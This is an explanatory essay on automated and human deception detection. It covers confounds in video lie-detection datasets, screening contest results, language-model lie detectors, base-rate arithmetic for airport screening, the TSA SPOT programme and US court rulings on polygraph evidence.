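
Many researchers use leave-one-out testing on the courtroom clips. They train the software on 120 clips, test it on the other one, and repeat until they have tested every clip. This makes good use of a small collection, but the same person can appear in both the training and test clips. In the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues used, one person appears 21 times. When one of those clips is the test, the software has already been trained on 20 others of the same person. If that person mostly lied, or mostly told the truth, the software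 can score well on those clips just by recognising the face.

Manual polygraph scoring does not have this problem, because the scorer applies fixed rules and does not learn from the other examinees. The remedy is to keep all of one person's material in either the training set or the test set. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of written and transcribed statements that keeps a code for each participant, where known, for this purpose. The same rule applies to video.

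Results from a recent program show how unusual the courtroom scores are. In *GenLie*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their software and several earlier programs separately on three collections: the courtroom set, tested by leaving out one clip at a time; MDPE, with 193 Chinese speakers and low stakes; and SEUMLD, with 3,224 segments of conversation with 76 people, which they describe as high-stakes. GenLie and two of the earlier programs scored as follows on the accuracy index, where 0.5 is chance.

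| Program | Courtroom clips | MDPE | SEUMLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenLie | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MAD-Net | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| FacialCueNet | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

These programs were trained on examples from each collection, so the drop did not come from testing them on unfamiliar material. They were close to perfect on the 121 courtroom clips and close to chance on two collections many times larger. The most likely explanation is that the courtroom clips contain clues unrelated to lying. For comparison, the National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 for laboratory polygraph tests, although those tests involved an examiner and a known event.

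GenLie's accuracy on the two larger collections was 63 and 64 per cent, close to what a program would score by answering "truthful" every time. Because most clips in both collections are truthful, that program would score 60 per cent on MDPE and about 65.5 per cent on SEUMLD.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the problem of familiar faces by adding a second network to identify the speaker and training the main network to make that identification harder. They report that this step was especially important on the courtroom clips because of "speaker bias". The precaution is sensible, but it does not replace a test on people who are not in the training data.

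#### Women labelled as liars

A model could also score above chance on the courtroom clips by detecting the speaker's sex instead of deception. Camara and colleagues found that only 35.3 per cent of the women's clips were truthful, compared with 78.6 per cent of the men's. These percentages imply that 44 of the 68 clips of women are lies, but only 9 of the 42 clips of men. A rule that called every woman a liar and every man truthful would be right about 77 of the 110 clips, or 70 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for the network that Camara and colleagues trained.

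They then tested that network on *Box of Lies*, a game from an American talk show in which a celebrity describes a hidden object and the opponent guesses whether the description is true. Men lie more often than women in those clips, the reverse of the earlier imbalance. The rule about women would score 43 per cent on them, and the network scored 44.1 per cent.

The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't prove that the network had learned to recognise women. But in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tested the shortcut by training a program to tell the speaker's sex and using its answer as a lie detector. Camara and colleagues list this method's score on the courtroom clips as 64.6 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for a program that uses the same kind of movement features without the sex classifier.

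Differences in filming can have the same effect. If the exonerated speakers mostly appear in interviews and the convicted ones mostly in court, software can separate the two by lighting, camera angle or picture quality. A person's sex or surroundings might also bias a human polygraph scorer. Unlike human scoring, training a machine learning model involves a search for any difference that predicts the label, including differences no researcher has noticed.

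### Lies told for entertainment or for research

Game shows and laboratories avoid the worst problem with verdicts, because somebody usually knows which statements were false.

| Dataset | Clips | Speakers | What people lie about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | Events at issue in criminal cases |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | What a picture shows |
| MU3D | 320 | 80 | Whether they like someone they know |
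| Box of Lies | 1,049 | 26 | A hidden object, on a talk show |
| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | Personal stories, on a British comedy show |

These datasets differ in how well the truth can be checked. In Bag-of-Lies, a laboratory dataset, anyone can compare the speaker's description with the picture. In MU3D, from Miami University, researchers have to rely on speakers' own reports of whom they like. Box of Lies labels segments of unclear truthfulness as deceptive, which helps explain why 82 per cent of its segments count as lies. Verbal deception research has a similar weakness. Borgese and colleagues class the ground truth in 22 of their 41 datasets as clear but not verifiable.

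The stakes are low in all four collections made outside court. Unlike a smuggler, who wants to seem unremarkable to an officer, a celebrity on a comedy show also wants to be entertaining, and may act suspiciously while telling the truth because it makes a better game.

Camara and colleagues tested whether software trained on such lies could detect serious ones. A network trained on Box of Lies classified 58.6 per cent of the courtroom clips correctly, slightly better than its 55.9 per cent on Box of Lies itself. They suggest that low-stakes lies could therefore be acceptable training material, but warn against generalising from two small collections. The warning is more important, because calling every courtroom clip truthful would be right 51.8 per cent of the time, and with 110 clips a lead of seven points could be chance. Adding the game show clips to the courtroom training data also lowered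 accuracy on courtroom clips from 68.6 to 56.8 per cent.

### Testing on unfamiliar collections

A stricter test is to train software on some video collections and try it on a different one. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) set up a benchmark for this. Software often does worse in such tests, which *SVC 2026* attributes to differences between collections in recording conditions and in how people behave.

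The benchmark led to an annual contest. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams received measurements of facial movement, apparent emotion and sound extracted from the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D. Teams first tried their programs on Box of Lies, and a final phase decided the ranking. Entrants had to submit their code and trained models so that the organisers could check the results. Such openness has been rare in polygraph research and is a real advantage of working with software.

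Of the 21 teams that finished, the best three reached accuracies of 62.4, 60.4 and 58.9 per cent, even though the programs could use sound as well as pictures. The top two had similar accuracy but made different errors. Their published scores, given to six decimal places, fit a final test of 599 clips in which the winner correctly identified 88 lies and 286 truthful statements, and the runner-up 157 lies and 205 truthful statements. There must have been at least 157 lies, so the winner missed at least 44 per cent of them. A security agency that wanted to catch liars might have preferred the runner-up.

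The 2026 contest added Box of Lies to the training material and used part of DOLOS for the first stage. *SVC 2026* reports that the winning team reached 71.4 per cent accuracy in the second stage, and that the next two of the 18 teams reached 57.6 and 57.2 per cent. Under the organisers' definitions, the scores imply that the second-placed program detected at most about 7 per cent of the lies. It labelled nearly everything truthful, and labelling everything truthful would have scored at least 56 per cent.

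The winning program did much better. It turned facial measurements into written descriptions, such as a muscle being "clearly active", and a language model assessed these for signs of mental effort, conflicting emotion and suppression. It caught at least 57 per cent of the lies, but it also flagged at least 18 per cent of the truthful clips, and possibly up to 38 per cent, depending on how many of the clips were lies.

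The best result on unfamiliar material has risen nine points in a year, although the two contests may have differed in difficulty. It is still more than 20 points below the scores several programs reach on the courtroom clips.

#### Measuring a pulse in a new place

In the second contest in 2026, teams had a much more basic task, estimating a person's heart rate from video. They had reliable measurements to compare against because a sensor recorded the real pulse. In the first phase, the teams trained their programs on four collections of videos and were tested on unseen videos from one of them. The best program's estimates were off by 3.2 beats per minute on average and had a correlation of 0.86 with the true rates.

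The second phase used videos of people in vehicles, taken from a collection that the first phase's training data did not include. The same team's average error rose to 17.8 beats per minute and its correlation fell to 0.04, so its estimates were almost unrelated to actual heart rates. The winner of that phase had an average error of 10.6 beats per minute and a correlation of 0.26. Only three teams took part, so better methods may exist. Still, a camera system that cannot measure pulse reliably in a new setting cannot replace a polygraph's sensors, regardless of how pulse relates to lying.

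### Language models that watch and explain

General-purpose AI models can be used despite the shortage of labelled clips, because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of other material. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah and colleagues (2025) tested two open video models without training them to detect lies. The models scored 51 and 52 per cent on the courtroom clips and about 50 per cent on MU3D.

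This was partly because the models missed behaviour visible in the videos. One described a woman in a courtroom clip as making minimal hand gestures, although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. Such models also processed few frames, in one case two per second. Miah and colleagues trained a smaller network specifically for the task, using ten frames per second. It reached 82 per cent on the courtroom clips from video alone, but only 54 per cent on MU3D.

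Programs were often more accurate with transcripts than with video. On MU3D, the best transcript-only program scored 68 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the best video-only program. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached nearly 80 per cent on the courtroom transcripts when given a few labelled examples. That score may overstate its ability to detect deception, because its internet training data may include coverage of famous trials that it could recognise from their transcripts.

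Current models are far better at describing video than the older ones in that study, so its scores do not set a limit on what is possible. But better perception would not help if the face carried little information about lying, or if the labels were wrong.

Researchers have since begun training general models to detect deception, rather than using them unmodified. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one to write a short report with visual cues, vocal cues, its reasoning and a verdict. They tested it on collections it had trained on and on collections it had not.

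| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| MU3D | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Average | 66.0% | 60.1% |

The average on unfamiliar collections is better than the roughly 54 per cent that two older programs scored in the same tests. Encouragingly, the program kept some of its advantage when the task changed from describing pictures to telling stories. But 60 per cent accuracy, with sound as well as video, still means that four in ten verdicts are wrong.

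*ThinkDeception* (2026) and *DeceptionX* (2026) both train models to reason step by step about the images and sound in a video before reaching a verdict. The developers hope that investigators will be able to check this reasoning. An investigator could watch the video and notice that a report mentions a gesture that never happened, but could not tell from the video whether a real gesture is a sign of lying.

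The reports may also be convincing without being accurate. Huang and colleagues trained their model on descriptions that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected, and scored its reports partly on how closely their wording matched such descriptions. A model can learn from this to write like an expert in deception without getting better at detecting it. Miah and colleagues found that asking models to give reasons lowered their accuracy on the courtroom clips and helped only occasionally elsewhere. This is a new risk for the guard or officer deciding whether to trust the result, because polygraph charts never came with a fluent written argument.

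### Machines and human judges

All 18 video results that Camara and colleagues compiled are better than the human judges' scores on the courtroom clips. The judges averaged 46.5 per cent on silent video and 56.5 per cent with sound and transcripts. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) gives a higher human figure of 62 per cent for the same clips, which would put people ahead of the weakest programs.

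There were only three judges, and they had not studied 120 labelled clips from the same collection first. A fairer comparison uses the programs' results on unfamiliar collections. Huang and colleagues report 60 per cent, still above the 54 per cent that Bond and DePaulo found for people across many studies, and the winner of the 2026 contest did better than that. The best software now probably beats an untrained stranger guessing from a short clip.

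Border officers rarely work like that. They can ask another question, check a ticket or call the hotel. None of these benchmarks measures what happens when an officer and the software work together.

### iBorderCtrl and AVATAR

Two projects took automated deception detection to real borders. iBorderCtrl, a European Union research project, ran from 2016 to 2019. Before their journey, travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam, and software would analyse small facial movements for signs of deception. A border officer would then see the resulting risk score.

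The project's reported accuracy of about 75 per cent came from a laboratory test that O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues described in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018). The test involved only about 30 volunteers, some of whom were told to lie. With 30 people, an observed accuracy of 75 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of between about 57 and 87 per cent. The volunteers also faced no penalty comparable to being refused entry.

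The later pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia also used volunteers. They could test whether the equipment worked at a border crossing and whether travellers would tolerate it, but they could not measure how many smugglers it would catch, because volunteers for a research project are unlikely to be smugglers.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld many of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, requiring wider access to material that was not specific to the project's technology but letting the agency keep information about the tools themselves confidential. The Court of Justice dismissed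 Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

Both courts ruled on access to documents, so neither decided whether the lie detector worked. In practice, the judgments mean that public funding does not guarantee that outsiders can fully see how such a system was developed and assessed. Secrecy also hampered the 2003 review of the polygraph.

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR, a kiosk where an animated agent interviews travellers while sensors record features such as voice and eye movements. They tried it at Bucharest airport and at the border crossing in Nogales, Arizona, where the participants were applying to a scheme for low-risk travellers. Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told CNBC in 2018 that its accuracy was generally 60 to 75 per cent and sometimes reached 80.

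This claim is more modest than many in the field, and it is plausible for controlled experiments. But a field trial with ordinary travellers can confirm the figure only if somebody independently finds out which of them lied. People who apply for a low-risk scheme are also among the least likely to be hiding something serious, so they are poor subjects for measuring sensitivity.

### Errors that fall unequally

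An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system works well for some people and badly for others. In the largest cross-cultural test so far, Huang and colleagues collected 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. The format is the same in every country, which removes one of the usual differences between datasets.

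Huang and colleagues' software was right 62.6 per cent of the time on average when trained and tested in the same country, and 57.7 per cent when tested in a different one. Two thirds of the clips are lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would score 66.7 per cent, and none of the 16 combinations of countries reached that. Huang and colleagues describe the cross-country result as strong generalisation, but the small drop is weak evidence of this because the software did worse than that baseline even within one country. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian collections, with 66 and 51 clips, are also too small for firm conclusions.

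The clearest evidence on ethnicity concerns emotion recognition, not lie detection. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran two commercial programs on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. A security system that used such scores would be more likely to flag Black passers-by even if they behaved no differently from white passers-by.

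Disability can cause errors before the software interprets anything. Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that programs for locating the eyes, mouth and other facial landmarks made larger errors on older people with dementia than on older people without it. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and a stroke can paralyse one side of it. Many autistic people avoid eye contact. A system that treats an unusual expression or gaze as suspicious could flag these people at every checkpoint that used the same software, because the errors would not be due to chance.

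MU3D is a starting point for measuring such gaps in deception detection, because its 80 speakers include equal numbers of Black and white men and women, each telling two truths and two lies. Miah and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used it, but they report only overall scores in their main results. Even with a full breakdown, a difference of 15 percentage points between the false positive rates for Black and white speakers could be due to chance, because there are only 80 truthful clips from each group.

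## What screening produces when real threats are rare

Even if a developer solved these problems and the system worked equally well in every airport and for every group of travellers, most of the people it flagged would still be innocent, because hardly anyone in an airport is planning an attack.

### How often a flag is right

Call the sensitivity *s*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *p*. In a crowd of *N* people, *Np* are real targets, and the system flags *Nps* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are innocent, and the system flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the real targets' share of all the flags. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

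PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In its 2003 polygraph review, the National Research Council compared two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people who take the same test, with an accuracy index of 0.90. One group is made up of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and the other of government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The table shows how many people fail the test at three thresholds.

| Sensitivity | Guilty suspects who fail | Innocent suspects who fail | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who fail per spy caught |
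|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 170 | 5 | 340 | 68 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 19 | 2 | 39 | 20 |

At 80 per cent sensitivity, 83 per cent of the suspects who fail are guilty, but only about one in 200 of the employees who fail is a spy. This is because very few employees are spies. The test is equally accurate for both groups, failing 16 per cent of the innocent people in each. These figures assume an accuracy index of 0.90, which the committee thought polygraph screening was unlikely to reach in practice, so the real proportion of spies among employees who fail would probably be even lower.

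The last column of the table is what the Council calls the false positive index, the number of innocent people flagged for each real target caught:

False positive index = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*s*

The positive predictive value equals 1/(1 + index). The ratio *f*/*s* depends on the test and its threshold, while (1 − *p*)/*p* depends only on who takes it. At 80 per cent sensitivity, *f*/*s* is 0.16/0.80, or 0.2. The index is also 0.2 for suspects, with one innocent suspect for every guilty one, but about 200 for employees, with 999 loyal employees for every spy.

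An agency can lower *f*/*s*, but usually not by enough to offset such a large difference in base rates. Raising the threshold until the test catches only two of the ten spies cuts the false positive index from 200 to 20. At 50 per cent sensitivity, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 wrongly fails 68 employees for each spy it catches, compared with about 230 for a test with an accuracy index of 0.80. Moving from the suspects to the employees multiplies the false positive index by about 1,000. The National Research Council therefore considered the base rate far more important than the threshold or the test's accuracy. That ranking applies to tests roughly as accurate as those it considered. A test that almost never flagged an innocent person could overcome a low base rate.

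Low base rates also make "per cent correct" misleading. At the strictest threshold, the test gives the right result for 99.5 per cent of employees while passing eight of the ten spies. Declaring all employees loyal without testing them would be right for 99.9 per cent of them.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, compared with about one in 1,250 among those who pass at the strictest threshold. Yet the committee found that officials widely believed anyone who passed was "cleared". It thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, could easily have passed a series of tests like those the bureau adopted after his arrest.

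### An airport example

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport, 10 of them with hostile intent, and a video system screens them with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It would flag 9 of the 10 travellers with hostile intent and about 5,000 of the other 99,990, so only about one in 560 of the people flagged would have hostile intent.

For one flag in ten to be right, the system could flag at most 81 innocent travellers along with the 9 real threats it flags. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.08 per cent without any loss of sensitivity.

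The example assumes a more accurate system than GenLie, the program by Zhang and colleagues, proved to be on the two larger collections of clips it was tested on. If scores follow the simple bell curves that the Council assumed, the example's error rates correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.98, while GenLie scored about 0.60 on those collections. Under the same assumption, a system with an index of 0.60, set to catch half the real threats, would flag 5 hostile travellers and about 36,000 innocent ones.

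The example's base rate of one in 10,000 is also far too high. An estimated 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at 176 American airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, so that rate would mean 130,000 would-be attackers. Nobody knows the true rate, but if it were one in 100 million, the system would flag about 5.6 million innocent travellers for each real threat.

A vendor could reply that the system is meant to detect more than attackers. If one traveller in 100 were carrying something seriously illegal, and the error rates were the same, about 15 per cent of flags would be correct. Customs officers might find that useful, but the vendor would then have to sell and test the system as a contraband detector.

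An agency can also raise the base rate by choosing whom to screen. The Council's example of "focused screening" was the hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, perhaps a sizable proportion of whom belonged to al-Qaeda. A test might be worth using on such a group even if it would be useless on a station concourse. A camera pointed at a crowd screens everyone, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them, so the base rate stays low.

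### The SPOT programme

The largest attempt to find dangerous travellers by their behaviour used human observers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By 2012 the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

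The officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and exchanging a few words with passengers. TSA trained them to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and the like, and they used a points system to turn what they saw into a score. The agency kept most of the list secret, but a later version included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. TSA estimated that observing a passenger took less than 30 seconds. If the score reached a threshold, the officers sent the passenger and any travelling companions for a pat-down, a search of their belongings and a casual conversation. They called the police if the score rose past a second threshold or they found something like a forged passport.

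Over two years, officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for this extra screening. They referred about 8,700 of those to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of the 61,000. Reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. The Federal Air Marshal Service passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely, if ever, learned the results.

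The arrest rate alone does not show whether SPOT worked. Police might have arrested as many people, or more, if officers had searched and questioned 61,000 randomly chosen passengers.

#### The comparison with random selection

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned a study comparing SPOT with random selection and published it in 2011. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT and 71,589 selected at random. The study defined high-risk passengers as those who had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or whom the police arrested. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find them, depending on the outcome measured.

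Even if these figures were sound, a method could be much better than random selection and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. In the airport example, random selection would find a hostile traveller once in 10,000 tries. The software's flags are correct about 18 times as often, but more than 99 per cent of them are still wrong.

GAO concluded that the figures were not sound. The officers knew which passengers SPOT had selected, so they may have searched the others less carefully. The points system also biased the comparison in SPOT's favor. Passengers selected by SPOT already had enough points for a referral, so they needed fewer additional points to reach the threshold for calling the police than randomly selected passengers, who usually started with few or none. Because passengers could be arrested only after meeting a police officer, SPOT would have produced more arrests even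 if both groups had contained the same share of offenders. The polygraph studies that relied on confessions had a similar flaw, because the test result affected whose guilt the police confirmed.

Officers did not always choose the random sample randomly. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Elsewhere, local officials excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check the procedure, nine of them in the last two months. The random and SPOT samples also differed by season. Officers collected 61 per cent of the random sample, but only 33 per cent of the SPOT sample, between July and September 2010.

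In a separate part of the study, the contractor examined records of nearly 248,000 referrals and found that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with high-risk outcomes. When GAO reanalysed the data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. GAO considered the records too unreliable to support either conclusion, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger.

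Also, no one knew whether people with forged papers or drugs behave like people planning an attack. In 2008 the JASON group, which advises the US government on science, criticised research that treated success in catching smugglers as success in catching terrorists. TSA reported in its 2012 plan for measuring SPOT's performance that it had no data on the relationship between the two.

Officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some behaviours differently.

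#### The department's reply

The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that the study's flaws were too small to overturn its result and that GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical methods. GAO answered that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the contractor's methods before extending it to the full set of records.

The department made a better point when it argued that most of the academic research concerns trivial lies told in laboratories, while a suicide bomber has far more at stake and may show it. This is a reason the laboratory results might not apply to SPOT, but it is not evidence that SPOT works. The department said it had supportive studies that it did not publish for security reasons. GAO had reviewed the research the department supplied, including a classified literature review, and did not change its conclusion.

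The department also said that SPOT was meant to detect signs of simple emotions, such as fear and stress, that justified a closer look, and not lies or terrorist acts. It quoted a 2008 National Research Council report, which found that scientific support for reading mental states from behaviour was strongest for simple emotions. The report described the support, in the same sentence, as weak for deception and "nonexistent for highly complex states". But GAO pointed out that the programme's purpose in TSA's strategic plan was to find people "with the intent to do harm". Even a programme that looked only for fear would need evidence that frightened travellers are more likely to be dangerous.

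#### How the programme ended

In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA cut the list of signs from 94 to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support the remaining signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the signs TSA cited them for, and together they covered 8 of the 36. The other 28 signs may still be useful, but TSA had already been employing people to look for such signs for a decade.

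In fiscal year 2017, TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme, abolished the post of behaviour detection officer and moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary checkpoint screening, according to GAO. But in August 2017 TSA began training ordinary screeners in the 36 signs, according to HSToday, a security trade publication. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) confirms that screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception. GAO also found that TSA had data on the effectiveness of baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behaviour detection.

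GAO showed that even after ten years of testing and use, TSA could not demonstrate that SPOT caught dangerous people, though GAO did not show that SPOT failed to catch them.

### What carries over to software

SPOT relied on officers, so its results do not measure how accurate software would be. Software does not tire and applies the same rule at every airport, so it should vary less than the officers did. GAO noted that research on automated systems combined with certain interview techniques was more promising than unaided observation.

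Software may also fail to compare passengers with what is normal at that checkpoint on that day, as the officers were instructed to do. Kühne and Paul found a similar practice in German airports, which they call "baselining". When a delayed flight makes a whole queue agitated, an officer can allow for that, but software can do so only if its developers have designed or trained it to.

The flaws in the 2011 study could easily recur in a trial of software. If guards know whom the system has flagged, they may search those people more thoroughly, and if police see only flagged people, they will arrest only flagged people. A trial that counts finding drugs and forged papers as successes provides little evidence about whether officers or software can detect attackers.

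The greatest difference between the officers and software is scale. The officers could watch only some of the passengers and referred few of them. In two years, 1.3 billion people passed through the programme's airports, or about 1.8 million a day. Software that screened them all with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag about 89,000 a day, more than the officers at 49 airports referred in two years. TSA estimated that a referral took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, 89,000 referrals a day would occupy about 2,400 officers for a full eight-hour shift, even with one officer per passenger.

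An agency could raise the threshold until the number of flags matched the staff available, but only by missing more of the real threats.

### Whether a false flag is cheap

Defenders of screening reply that a false flag leads only to a short conversation. The National Research Council accepted that an agency can reasonably set a threshold that flags more people when false positives have minor consequences.

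In the airport example, 5,000 conversations of five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or 46 hours for each of the 9 real threats. That would be well worth the time if the conversations reliably exposed the attackers. But with one attacker in 100 million travellers, finding each one would take about 460,000 hours of conversation, or more than 200 working years. The argument therefore depends on how rare attackers are as well as how short the conversations are.

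Flagged passengers also usually face more than a conversation. A SPOT referral included a pat-down and a bag search, and it extended to the passenger's companions, who had shown no suspicious behaviour. A flag for hostile intent is hard to clear because no search can prove that a person has no bad intentions. The Council quotes a 2002 report by a commission on FBI security, which noted that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. According to the commission, the officers concerned were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

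The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Errors caused by a disability recur, so the system may flag some travellers on almost every trip and others never, a difference that an average delay of a few minutes per traveller does not show. If errors were random instead, a false positive rate of 5 per cent would give someone who flew 20 times a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

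SPOT also drew complaints of racial profiling. TSA investigators concluded that a manager at Newark airport had directed some profiling, and TSA dismissed the manager. At Boston, officers alleged in writing that colleagues were selecting passengers by ethnic or racial appearance. The department's inspector general found no indication of racial profiling to meet quotas there, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 20 said they had not witnessed profiling and 5 said it was happening at their airport. GAO could not check these accounts against the referral records because SPOT's database did not record race.

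GAO also described a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the higher number "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

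Similar problems affect TSA screening in general. GAO told Congress that TSA's civil rights staff reviewed 2,059 complaints made between October 2015 and February 2018 and found signs of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in about half. TSA officials told GAO that body scanners and other practices could cause passengers who are transgender, have disabilities or wear religious headwear to be selected for extra screening more often. TSA had not collected the data needed to find out how often this happened.

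### Whether further tests can correct the first

A flag could also lead to further tests, as an abnormal mammogram can lead to a biopsy. The National Research Council calls this serial testing. People who test positive go on to the next test, and anyone who tests negative at any stage is cleared.

In principle, further testing could overcome even a very low base rate. Suppose the 5,009 people flagged in the airport example take a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the video system. About 8 real threats and 250 innocent people remain flagged, so about one flag in 32 is correct. After a third such test, about 7 real threats and 12 innocent people remain, and more than a third of the flags are correct. But about 3 of the original 10 threats have been missed by then, because each test misses some.

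These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A nervous but innocent traveller whom the camera flags for looking tense will probably seem tense to an interviewer too. If half the innocent people fail the second test because of the same nervousness, 2,500 of them remain alongside the 8 real threats, and only about one flag in 310 is correct.

The later tests must also be accurate. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled, unaided human judges called 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths deceptive. A guard who questioned everyone flagged and judged them at those rates would clear about 5 of the 9 real threats and still suspect about 1,950 innocent travellers. About one in 460 of the people still under suspicion would be a real threat, compared with one in 560 before questioning. The Council found the same weakness in screening for spies, where no known test was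 both more accurate than the polygraph and suitable as a second stage.

Airports have one good second stage, a physical search, because whether a bag contains a bomb or a gun doesn't depend on the passenger's mood. If an airport has the staff to search 5,000 of its 100,000 travellers, random selection would include an average of 0.5 of the 10 hostile travellers, while the system in the example would include 9. For an agency that would carry out those searches anyway, this is a real gain, even if nearly every flag is wrong. The gain depends on hostile travellers carrying something a search can find, and on the software being as accurate as the example assumes.

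## What courts have required of lie detection evidence

An agency that screens travellers can decide for itself how many wrong flags to accept, but a lawyer who wants a jury to hear a lie detector result must first persuade a judge to admit it. American judges have been ruling on such requests for a century.

### From general acceptance to error rates

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to call an expert who had given him an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the trial judge's refusal because the test had not yet gained general acceptance among specialists. Judges who applied this standard did not have to examine the research themselves. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) that federal and state courts had uniformly rejected polygraph evidence under this standard until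 shortly before that case.

The Supreme Court replaced the Frye standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. Some states still apply Frye, but federal judges must now decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* lists the main considerations: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Judges can weigh these as they see fit.

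The questions about testing and error rates concern criterion validity. Peer review and general acceptance are indirect signs of it, since they show what other specialists think. The list does not include base rates, which matter less at trial because prosecutors already have other evidence tying the defendant to a particular crime.

### The Scheffer case

Edward Scheffer, an American airman, was working as an informant on drug investigations when the Air Force asked him for a urine sample. Before the result came back, he took a polygraph test, and the examiner saw no deception when he denied using drugs since joining the service. The sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken any and asked to use the polygraph result as support. The judge refused because Military Rule of Evidence 707 banned all polygraph evidence.

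The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". He cited one estimate that polygraphs were about 87 per cent accurate in laboratory studies, and another, by two critics, that they did little better than a coin toss in the field. He concluded that, given this disagreement, a government could reasonably exclude the evidence altogether.

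Eight justices accepted this argument about reliability. Only four accepted Thomas's further arguments that jurors might defer too readily to a polygraph expert and that disputes about the test would distract them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four, doubted that a total ban was wise. The ruling allows governments to exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to, and the Court did not settle how accurate the test is.

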